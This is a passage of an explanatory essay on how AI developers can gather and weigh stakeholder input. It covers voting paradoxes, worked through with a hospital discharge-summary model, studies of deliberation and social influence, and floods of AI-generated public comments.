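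Jauhar and colleagues also repeat a disputed claim as an example of co-optation by powerful stakeholders. Citing news articles in VentureBeat and Vox, they describe scholars' concerns that technology magnates use existential risk from AI, which mainly means the risk of human extinction, as a "smokescreen" to prevent regulation of present harms. Many people who warn of extinction consider it a real danger that governments must prepare for now. Anyone who runs a consultation on AI rules may have to decide how much time to give each side.

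People who warn of extinction and people who warn of present harms can both make a case for urgency. Extinction would be the most severe harm possible, and nobody could reverse it. Waiting is dangerous if safeguards take years to develop, but people disagree about how likely extinction is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reached human level. Outsiders can't check this judgement the way they can check an error rate. Present harms, such as arrests after a false match, are smaller but much better documented, and some are also irreversible for the people concerned.

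AI companies can have a commercial interest in either side of the debate over extinction risk. Heads of AI companies signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but so did many academics and others with no stake in those companies. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, took the opposite position and argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) rejects most of the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper discloses this affiliation, so readers can take it into account when they assess the argument.

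Swoboda and colleagues examine four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more investment in AI, executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians legislating for the future instead of the present. They find little evidence that such talk caused any of these. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed others on deepfakes, which shows that politicians can still act on present harms. However, a handful of cases can't establish how companies usually behave. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because measures against one kind of risk may do nothing about another.

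Hoes and Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 people, one of which included British as well as American participants. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. All three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, and opinion may have changed since.

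This is fairly good evidence that headlines about extinction don't make the public forget about present harms. It doesn't show whether companies use the subject in lobbying, which was the original accusation. The EU's Code of Practice gives the critics some support, because the risks it requires companies to assess include loss of control over a model but not discrimination. But there is no evidence that warnings about extinction helped the companies that had lobbied for this, and having to assess loss of control is itself a form of regulation.

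The smokescreen accusation is therefore plausible for particular companies but unproven as a general claim, and it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Someone running a consultation should hear evidence on both kinds of risk, in separate sessions if necessary. They could also ask every company that attends what it has lobbied for on each kind of risk, and compare the answers with public lobbying records.

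## What goes wrong when unequal participants vote or deliberate together?

Checking claims of urgency and expertise helps developers decide whom to hear, but those people will still disagree, and their views have to be turned into a decision. Jauhar and colleagues compare two ways of doing this, voting and consensus building.

A vote gives a clear answer if the options are distinct, and everyone counts equally unless the developers decide otherwise. But the project managers word the options and choose how much each vote counts. Jauhar and colleagues point out that giving everyone an equal vote is also the managers' choice.

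In consensus building, participants talk until they reach a solution together. Jauhar and colleagues treat consensus building and sorting as one method, although developers do the sorting themselves. Inclusive sorting keeps all comments and groups them by urgency or some other criterion. In selective sorting, developers can drop some comments, and the people who made them may never find out.

Consensus building and comment sorting are clearer when treated separately, because they go wrong in different ways. Participants who seek a consensus have to persuade one another, so a domineering speaker can distort the result. Developers who sort comments may misunderstand or discard some of them.

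Jauhar and colleagues think voting may suit trained experts, but they don't explain why it may turn out badly where power is very unequal. The likely reasons are that powerful participants can influence who takes part, how the options are worded and how much each vote counts, and that other voters may depend on them.

### Nine voters and three options

Suppose the hospital's language model makes too many mistakes in its discharge summaries, and nine people have to choose between three responses:

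- A: pay the vendor to improve the model.
- B: keep the present model and have doctors check a sample of the summaries.
- C: drop the model and have doctors write the summaries again.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four vendor staff | A | B | C |
| Three hospital managers | B | C | A |
| Two patients | C | A | B |

The vendor staff want to keep their contract and would like a bigger one. The managers want to save money, and A costs the most. The patients care about accuracy and trust the current model least.

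If the group compares two options at a time, A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2, and C beats A by 5–4. Each option loses to one of the others, so the group has no overall favourite. This is called a Condorcet cycle. The chair could hold a vote between two of the options and then put the winner up against the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
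| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The option the chair holds back until the second vote always wins. So a chair who knows roughly what people want can get any of the three results, even though everyone votes honestly and the majority wins every vote.

Many groups have no cycle. If the options differed only in how many summaries the doctors check, and everyone preferred options closer to their own favourite, one option would beat each of the others. The order of the votes then wouldn't matter.

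The chair could avoid the problem of order by asking everyone to vote once, for their first choice. A then wins 4–3–2. But the wording of the ballot then matters more. If the managers write the ballot and list a cheap and an expensive version of A, the vendor staff might split evenly between them. Each version would get two votes, and B would win with three.

The vendor could send more people. With six staff instead of four, A would beat B by 8–3 and C by 6–5. A would then win whatever the order of the votes, even though nobody had made a new argument for it.

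Weights can help the patients instead. If each patient's vote counts three times, the first choices come to 4–3–6 and C wins. The hospital could defend this by arguing that people's influence should be proportional to their stakes. But C wins with any weight above two, and A wins with any weight below two. A developer who sets the weights after seeing the ballots is in effect choosing the result, so the hospital should fix them beforehand.

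The basis for the weights also matters. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), a paper about building AI systems from parts that many people supply, suggests that votes could be weighted by contribution. The researchers ran their systems centrally and did not test this. In the hospital, weighting by contribution would give the most votes to the vendor, which contributed the model, and very few to the patients. That is a bad way to decide how much checking the summaries need, even if it might be fair for sharing revenue.

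Finally, some voters may depend on others. C beats A by a single vote, so the vendor needs to win over only one manager, perhaps one who hopes to work for it someday. If she ranks A first and B second, A beats both B and C. A secret ballot would help if the vendor pressured her personally, because it couldn't check how she voted. But if the vendor threatened to raise the price for the whole hospital, a secret ballot wouldn't help, because all three managers would have a reason to give in even in private.

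These problems suggest that training does not make a vote safe. Experts can vote sensibly when they share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, as when three engineers choose between two ways of cleaning the same data. But the specialists in the middle stage of an AI project often work for one employer, and a junior engineer may hesitate to vote against her boss even if training has made her better informed.

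Some of the trouble comes from having a single winner. A group with a budget for several projects can use a proportional rule instead. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes one that its designers developed with citizens. A citizen committee defined the areas in which projects should have an impact, and these became part of the formula for choosing which projects to fund. The rule extends the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Afterwards, each voter gets a receipt showing how their part was spent.

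If the nine people at the hospital had £90,000 to spend in this way, the two patients would control £20,000. They could fund a telephone line for questions about the summaries, whatever the other seven wanted. But a proportional rule can't settle whether to drop the model, because the hospital must either keep it or drop it.

### Letting stakeholders set the weights

Developers can also let participants decide how much each vote should count, as Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a donor such as a shop has surplus food, a dispatcher at the charity chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity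 wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

The process had four steps:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions gave facts such as the travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation.
2. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact, which produced a formula that could score any recipient on their behalf. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 people who completed every stage, ten preferred the formula that the program had learned and five preferred their own.
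3. For each new donation, every participant's formula ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. If there are m options, this rule gives m − k points to the option in position k, and the option with the most points comes first.
4. A dispatcher saw the top twelve recipients, with each group's average ranking of them, and made the final choice.

In the hospital example, the Borda rule gives two points for a first choice and one for a second:

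A = 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 10

B = 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 10

C = 4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

The rule scores all the options at once, so the order of voting no longer matters, but the list of options still affects the result. If the managers add a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B, B beats A 19–16. This was less of a risk for the food charity, because its options were real organisations and nobody could easily invent another.

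The way researchers ask a question can also change the answer. One of the charity's decision-makers prioritised practical matters like travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but income and poverty when she wrote general rules. She chose the formula based on her comparisons because she thought it was more realistic.

#### Who got the votes

All but one of the participants thought a vote's weight should depend on the voter's role. *WeBuildAI* reports the average share of voting weight they assigned to each group. The researchers divided each group's share equally among its members.

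| Group | Members | Votes out of 100 | Votes per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

With equal votes, the staff would have had only 13 out of 100. The participants gave the charity, which already ran the service, more than three times that share, mainly because its staff managed the operation and knew the whole system. They gave donors the least because donors have nothing more to do with the food once it leaves their premises, and the donors agreed.

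These are good reasons, based on expertise and involvement. But some participants may also have been deferring to the charity, which had recruited them from its contact list and supplied the recipient organisations with food they depended on. Five people discussed the weights at an early workshop with a staff member present, and the researchers interviewed the others individually.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, though the researchers planned to include the clients themselves later. The participants were nearly all white, and those who answered a survey had an average household income of $65,700. The excluded clients probably had more at stake than anyone else, and no choice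 of weights could help them because they had no vote.

#### How well the algorithm worked

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. They measured how unevenly donations were distributed using the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
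|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without making the drives longer. This doesn't show that the voting was responsible. The dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and any program that considers the whole list would avoid that habit. Choosing recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. Testing whether the weights helped would require comparing them with equal votes on the same donations.

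The project's transparency had mixed effects on trust. Most participants were reassured to see that the other groups shared their basic aims. But one volunteer discovered that the staff put little weight on poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less. A staff member learned that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. A single combined score would not have revealed either of these differences.

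Lee and colleagues think participants would struggle to manipulate the system, because each person's formula affects many decisions that nobody can predict. This is plausible for daily food deliveries, but not for a single decision whose options everybody knows. In the hospital's Borda vote, A and B tie with ten points each. If one of the vendor's staff pretends to like B least, B drops to nine points and A wins.

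### Who speaks in a small group

The advantage of discussion over all these voting rules is that people can change their minds. The patients might convince the managers that a sample of checks is too risky. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion in deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. But somebody has to make those arguments, and some people get much less time to speak than others.

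*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose how to share money its members would earn later in the session, such as by letting everyone keep their own earnings or guaranteeing a minimum income. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimous vote. Members talked for about 25 minutes on average, without active moderation, and then voted by secret ballot.

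An equal share of the conversation would be 20% per person. The table shows the share that the average woman and the average man took.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: woman / man | Unanimous rule: woman / man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% / 21.8% | 17.9% / 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% / 22.2% | 17.6% / 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% / 25.5% | 17.3% / 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% / 18.3% | 17.8% / 28.9% |

Men spoke significantly more than women in five of the eight combinations, and women never spoke significantly more than men. Women did worst when they were the only woman in a group that decided by majority. A lone woman did much better when the group had to be unanimous, probably because the others couldn't reach a decision without her.

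People who spoke more also seemed more influential. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group, and the only woman in a group under majority rule never came first. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant trace part of this to how people interrupted one another. When women were few and the majority decided, the interruptions they received were more often negative, and these women then seemed less influential both to themselves and to others.

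Differences of opinion don't seem to explain the gap in speaking time. The gap remained when Karpowitz and colleagues accounted for whether each person agreed with the majority beforehand, so women probably didn't speak less just because others had already said what they thought. But the experiment had only six to ten groups for each combination, all the participants were white, and the researchers measured who seemed influential, not whose preferences won. Later research found that groups were more generous to the poor when the women in them had more authority, so the inequality can affect decisions too.

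#### Would a unanimous rule protect patients?

Two patients in a meeting with seven vendor staff and managers are outnumbered, as the women were in many of these groups. Requiring a unanimous decision might help the patients for the same reason, although a difference in gender is not the same as depending on a hospital for treatment.

The unanimous rule, however, protects anyone who is outnumbered, and that may be the stronger party. A lone man in a group with four women took 28.9% of the conversation under this rule, when an equal share would have been 20%. A single vendor representative among eight patients could benefit in the same way and would also have a veto.

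Requiring unanimity also favours whoever is happy with things as they are. If the nine people in the hospital example can't agree, the present model stays in use, perhaps without even the sample checks. The managers might accept that, but the patients would get the option they trust least. A group that needs a unanimous decision should therefore agree in advance what happens if it can't reach one. Pausing the model until the group agrees would put the pressure on the vendor instead.

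Karpowitz and colleagues suggest a unanimous rule where women are outnumbered and majority rule where they are a large majority. They also found that the average woman spoke longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority. This suggests that the hospital's patients should meet on their own before they meet the vendor.

### Why Deliberative Polls showed little domination

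Evidence from Deliberative Polls is more encouraging. A sample of the public, usually chosen at random, discusses a policy in small groups and fills in the same questionnaire before and after. Researchers analysed 21 of these polls, on topics from health care to foreign policy, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Because each group discussed several issues, the researchers could study 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue.

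The researchers wanted to know whether groups moved towards the opinions that their more advantaged members held at the start. They counted men, people with more education and people with higher incomes as advantaged. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they measured domination as:

domination = s × (group's average opinion afterwards − group's average opinion beforehand)

Here s is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. Suppose a group's average opinion starts at 0.60 and its men's average at 0.70. The domination score is 0.05 if the group's average rises to 0.65, towards the men's opinion, and −0.05 if it falls to 0.55.

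The average score was 0.008 for gender, −0.013 for education and almost exactly zero for income. Groups moved towards the advantaged members' starting opinion slightly less than half the time. The average participant's opinion on an issue moved by about 0.2, so these results weren't due to everyone keeping their original views. The advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

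This is strong evidence that well-organised discussions needn't systematically favour the views of advantaged people. The average could still be near zero if advantaged people dominated some groups and other groups moved the opposite way for different reasons. The result doesn't contradict the gender experiment, because men may speak more and seem more influential without moving the group's opinion towards their own, and because the two kinds of discussion differed in several other ways.

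| Feature | Gender experiment | Deliberative Polls |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students and local residents who signed up | Mostly random samples of the public |
| Group size | 5 | About 15 on average |
| Moderation | None during the discussion | Light |
| Information | A description of several ways to share the money | Balanced briefing papers, and sessions with panels of experts |
| Outcome | A group decision about the members' own earnings | Private questionnaires, with no group decision required |

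Nobody can tell from this comparison which difference mattered most, because they all occur together. The information probably helped, because a confident speaker has less of an advantage over people who have all read a balanced briefing and can question experts who disagree. Not having to make a group decision probably helped too, since nobody has to wear down the last opponent and people can change their minds without announcing it.

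Moderation is a less certain explanation for unequal speaking time. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often try to bring out a range of views and pay less attention to whether everyone speaks for the same amount of time. A hospital that wants equal speaking time should ask its moderator to track how long each person speaks.

Neither study involved the kind of power a vendor has over a hospital, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The participants in the experiment were strangers who could not punish one another afterwards, and the study of the polls measured advantage by gender, education and income. A moderator can stop the vendor from interrupting a patient, but can't stop it from raising its prices or make the patient feel comfortable criticising her doctor.

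The hospital could reduce this problem by using the format of the polls. Randomly chosen patients would discuss the summaries in small groups without the vendor. The vendor's engineers would answer questions on a panel with independent experts who could correct them, and the patients would give their opinions in an anonymous questionnaire. This would let the vendor share what it knows without voting or joining the discussion. To avoid tokenism, the hospital would have to commit beforehand to acting on the patients' answers.

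## Why and when should developers collect all input before they judge it?

An anonymous questionnaire lets people give their views before anyone can pressure them. Jauhar and colleagues propose a similar approach for groups in which power is very unequal. They write that "it may make sense for the developers to gather all input first" and then use their own judgement about what to incorporate, instead of holding a vote.

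Collecting input "first" could mean collecting it before the participants have influenced one another, so that it is separate, or before the developers have settled on a course, so that it is early. In the full sense, it requires both. If the hospital signs a contract for the language model and then sends every patient a private questionnaire, the answers are separate but late. If it instead invites the patients and the vendor to an open meeting before it decides anything, the input is early but not separate, because the patients hear the vendor before they speak.

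Jauhar and colleagues require neither. Their wording would allow developers to gather all input at a joint meeting, and they leave it "up to the discretion of the developers" whether to ask before or after choosing a course of action. This discretion weakens the proposal a lot. Developers who have already chosen a plan will tend to look for ways to improve it in the input, and may overlook reasons to drop it. Asking late also favours the powerful, who have often spoken to the developers privately by then, just as industry had contact with the US Environmental Protection Agency long before the public could comment on its air pollution rules. The patients would be commenting on a plan that the vendor had helped to shape.

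A reasonable argument for asking later is that people find it easier to respond to something concrete. Most patients could say what is wrong with a sample summary of a medical record, even though few could say how a model should write one. The hospital could get this benefit by showing patients several rough versions, including one that a doctor wrote without the model, and telling them it has not chosen one. Its developers will probably already favour one version, so they should not show participants the dated record of their plan until all the answers are in.

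### What separate collection protects

Someone with unusual information may keep quiet once a discussion has moved in another direction. A night nurse might know that the model mixes up two patients with the same surname, but not mention it if everyone else is talking about layout. If she writes this down before the meeting, the developers will have it whatever the group discusses.

Early speakers also influence what others talk about. If the vendor's engineer begins by asking how the summaries could be shorter, the next speaker will probably talk about length too. Frey and van de Rijt argue in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* that influence does harm when people decide one after another, as they do when a chair goes round the table. If everyone writes down their input before the discussion, no earlier speaker can influence it.

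Separate collection matters most for people who depend on someone else in the room. In a 1951 experiment, Solomon Asch found that some people would give an obviously false answer after hearing everyone else give it. When Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, anonymous participants still conformed, but significantly less. A patient who wants to criticise her own doctor has more reason to stay silent than Asch's participants, who had nothing to fear from the others, so the hospital should have someone outside it receive the answers and remove names and other identifying details.

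A full set of separate answers also shows who is missing, which people rarely notice in a lively meeting. If the hospital compares the replies with its list of invitations, it may find that no patients who speak little English have answered, and it can then ask some of them.

Separate records also make it harder for a group to prevail by sending more people. If six of the vendor's staff give the same reason for keeping the model, the developers can treat it as one reason and judge it on its merits. They lose this protection if they just count or average the answers.

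### How one early speaker can change an estimate

Suppose five people estimate how many of the next 1,000 discharge summaries will contain a serious mistake. They write down 10, 25, 30, 40 and 45, and the average is 30:

(10 + 25 + 30 + 40 + 45) / 5 = 30

Now suppose that they meet instead, and the vendor's engineer, whose estimate is 10, speaks first. Each of the others moves halfway from their own estimate towards hers:

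(10 + 17.5 + 20 + 25 + 27.5) / 5 = 20

The group's estimate has fallen by a third, although nobody has learned anything new about the summaries. The engineer's share of the influence has risen from 20% to 60%. The other four originally averaged 35, so:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 20

Suppose doctors then check the summaries and find 32 serious mistakes. The separate estimates were off by 2 on average as a group, and the estimates from the meeting by 12. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use a formula that helps to explain the difference:

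squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. The formula holds for any set of numbers.

| | Separate estimates | Engineer speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 30 | 20 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 154 | 181.5 |
| Diversity | 150 | 37.5 |
| Squared error of the average | 4 | 144 |

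The individuals were not very accurate in either case. When they answered separately, some guessed too high and others too low, so most of their errors cancelled out. After the engineer spoke, everyone's estimate was too low. The estimates ranged from 10 to 27.5, so a manager reading them would see five people in fairly close agreement and no hint that the true figure was 32.

An early speaker can also pull the group closer to the truth, as the engineer would have if only 12 summaries had contained mistakes. But the others couldn't have known from her number alone whether she was right. If developers collect the estimates separately, they can compare them, see that hers is unusually low, and ask her for evidence.

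The example also shows why developers shouldn't rely on a plain average. If the vendor sent three more people who all wrote 10, the average of the separate estimates would fall from 30 to 22.5, and the median, the middle value, would fall from 30 to 17.5. Counting the vendor's four answers as one would bring both back to 30.

### Delphi and nominal groups

One objection to separate collection is that people learn from discussion. A patient may not realise until a doctor tells her that checking every summary would take doctors away from the wards. *Envisioning Communities* (2021), a paper on AI projects for social good, recommends deliberation over surveys and voting because it can uncover values shared by people with different outlooks.

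Developers can have both if they collect input before the discussion and again afterwards. Two established methods work roughly this way. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer a question separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends them a summary of all the answers, often with reasons, and they can revise their own. This continues for several rounds, and the participants never have to meet. In a nominal group, people sit in the same room but first write down their ideas in silence. They then read them out in turn, discuss them, and rank them privately.

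The hospital could adapt these methods as follows:

1. Give everyone the same short briefing, after someone independent of the vendor has checked it.
2. Ask each person for their answers and reasons, separately.
3. Send everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. Hold a discussion, after the patients have had a chance to meet on their own.
5. Ask everyone the same questions again, separately, and keep both sets of answers.

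Developers can compare the two sets of answers. If patients have changed their minds and can explain why, they have probably learned something. If their answers have moved towards the vendor's but their reasons haven't changed, they may have felt pressure.

Early evidence for this combination is encouraging but limited. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, people who made estimates after a group discussion were more accurate than people who worked alone. But those who worked alone gave only one estimate each, while the groups had more than one attempt, so practice might explain the result.

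### Experiments on social influence

Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's estimates for another two, and nothing for the last two, which controlled for the effect of practice. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accurate answers, so their only reason to conform was that the others might know better.

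Even this mild influence made the estimates converge. The groups' combined answers did not become significantly more accurate, and the true answer ended up nearer the edge of each group's range of estimates. Seeing other people's answers also made students more confident. Such confident, close agreement could easily mislead developers into thinking the matter was settled.

Since diversity fell while the error of the group's answer hardly changed, the formula implies that individual students moved closer to the truth on average. Influence can therefore benefit participants even when it doesn't improve the information that developers receive.

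How the estimates were combined also made a large difference. Switzerland had 198 registered murders that year. The median of the students' first estimates was 170, but the average was 838 because a few students guessed far too high. Some entered absurdly large numbers for fun to see how far they could move the average.

#### Equal and centralised networks

A larger experiment, by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, produced results more favourable to influence. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn Study*, they divided more than 1,300 online participants between two kinds of 40-person network and a control group without contact. Everyone in the equal networks had the same number of contacts, while the centralised networks had one person connected to everyone else. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and could then revise their estimates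 twice, each time after seeing the average of their contacts' answers.

| Condition | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Equal network | Fell by 10% |
| Centralised, with the central person's estimate pulling towards the truth | Fell by 43% |
| Centralised, with the central person's estimate pulling away from the truth | Rose by 19% |
| No contact | No significant change |

Equal networks probably improved because people with accurate estimates changed them less, so the others gradually moved towards those estimates. In centralised networks, the result depended mostly on one person, whom the researchers had picked at random. In a meeting about an AI system, the central person would more likely be a senior doctor or the vendor's representative. Such people may know a lot about some questions, but Centola told Penn Engineering that opinion leaders stayed just as influential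 when the conversation moved beyond their expertise. Centola identifies centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds in a later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022).

A follow-up experiment did not clearly reproduce the benefit of equal networks. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question in an online chat for three minutes, while the rest exchanged only numerical estimates, in a simple version of the Delphi method. The average estimate became more accurate in 54% of the discussions and 45% of the numerical exchanges, and neither figure differed significantly from chance.

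Whether discussion helped or harmed a group's accuracy depended on its members' first estimates. Discussion improved accuracy in 69% of groups when most first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, but in only 40% when most were on the other side. Groups were also more likely to improve when their most talkative member started on the correct side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. Becker and colleagues suspect that influence would be even more uneven in real organisations, where people also differ in status.

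Centralised influence sometimes produces more accurate group estimates than equal influence. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that this happened when a few of the first estimates were wildly high. Extreme guesses distort a plain average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one. Developers can more easily use a median, which also limits the effect of extreme guesses and gives nobody extra influence. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a mathematical model to argue that the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate a group is at the start.

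#### What the experiments mean for developers

These results support collecting separate answers before a discussion, even though they don't show that separate answers are generally more accurate. Developers usually can't tell in advance whether the most influential person in a discussion will be right. If they collect separate answers first, they can still hold a discussion later and compare the results, but if they start with the discussion, they can't find out what people would have said without it. Separate collection is therefore a sensible default even for developers who expect the discussion to help.

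These experiments all used questions with a correct answer, and the participants were mostly strangers with no power over one another. The results give little guidance on questions of value, such as whether patients would accept a few more mistakes to get home sooner. An average is less useful for such questions because opposing views don't cancel out as errors do. If half the patients want to see a doctor's name on every summary and the other half don't care, the developers need to know about both groups. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people copy one another even more when there is no correct answer, but did not test this.

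### Rigged invitations and questions

Collecting input separately can't correct a bad list of participants. If the vendor recommends 30 satisfied patients and the hospital surveys only them, their answers will be unrepresentative, even though they are private and sincere. An open invitation has a different problem. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that participants in such processes are generally self-selected, so the results may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. The hospital could draw a random sample of recent patients and pay them for their time, and separately approach groups that a small random sample might miss.

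Developers can also rig the questions. A survey that asks only about the length and layout of the summaries will produce no objections to the model, however honestly people answer. Developers can reduce this risk by having a few participants review the questions beforehand and by asking everyone what the survey left out.

Even with good invitations and questions, all the input ends up with the developers. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* describes how someone at the centre of a network is almost certain to receive all the critical information, but can also become a bottleneck that does more harm than good. Collecting all input before judging it puts developers in that central position. This protects participants from one another but not from the developers, whose own judgement needs separate safeguards.

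### Floods of submissions

An open call for input can also attract more submissions than anyone can read. The effort of writing a comment used to limit the number, but AI has made writing one much easier. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 examples of tasks where this has happened, including public comments on regulations.

In a disputed case from June 2025, the board of a regional air quality agency in Southern California voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing it. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology republished, found that the comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, a public affairs consultant with industry ties had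 hired CiviClick, and environmental and health advocates wanted officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

Real people can use a platform like CiviClick to send a message they agree with, so its involvement doesn't prove that the comments were fake. According to Planning Magazine, the emails swayed the decision. This is possible, since two changed votes would have reversed it, but the number of emails alone can't show why board members voted as they did.

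Other public bodies have had similar trouble. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving large amounts of seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that AI-generated replies have inundated US agencies that ask companies about products the agencies might buy. A hospital looking for a language model could well have the same problem.

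Comment totals can be inflated without anyone writing more comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that the US government's comment website used to ask how many people an attached file represented. Anyone could enter a number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the public total. When they tested this on one proposal, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, when the true number was a little over 164,000. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

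Developers should therefore pay little attention to how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments for the US government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law on rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. The substance is what matters, and agencies can overlook the few comments that would improve a rule when the total is high.

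Even if the number of comments doesn't affect the decision, someone still has to read them all. At three minutes each, 20,000 comments would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's working time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and flag near-duplicates from a single source. Agencies would disclose any weights they gave to different kinds of comment and record how they dealt with each objection.

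Grouping by issue is the more robust of these measures, because a language model can word the same complaint in 20,000 different ways. But grouping could hide the one comment from a night nurse who has noticed something new, so somebody should read every comment that fits no group and a random sample of the rest.

A hospital has an advantage over a public agency here because it knows who its patients are. It could give each invited patient a link that works once, and have an outside organisation check identities and pass on the answers without names. Anyone else could still write in through an open channel. The developers would search those messages for facts and arguments but wouldn't count them.

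### Letting urgent claims interrupt

Waiting for all the input conflicts with the rule that urgent claims come first. If the nurse reports on the third day of a three-week consultation that summaries are leaving out allergies, the hospital can't set her message aside until the deadline.

Collecting input stage by stage solves part of this problem. Developers could go further than the stage-by-stage collation that Jauhar and colleagues recommend by setting a separate deadline for each major decision. The hospital might spend two weeks collecting views on which records the model should use, make that decision, and then start a new round on how doctors should check the summaries. Developers would judge each claim by the end of its round and could use the answers from one round to inform the next.

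Some claims can't wait even two weeks, so someone has to read each submission as it arrives. This person should look only for urgent problems and shouldn't be on the team that makes the final decision, or the team would start forming its views from the earliest replies. A patient safety officer could do this in a hospital.

The response should cover only what is urgent. The hospital could pause the model the same day, tell staff and patients about the missing allergies, and continue the consultation on whether to keep the model. News of the fault is relevant and will rightly affect later answers. The hospital should note who answered before the announcement and let them revise their answers.

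An interruption should also be easy to reverse, as a pause is. Otherwise, powerful participants could avoid the whole process by declaring an emergency.

### Choosing between the methods

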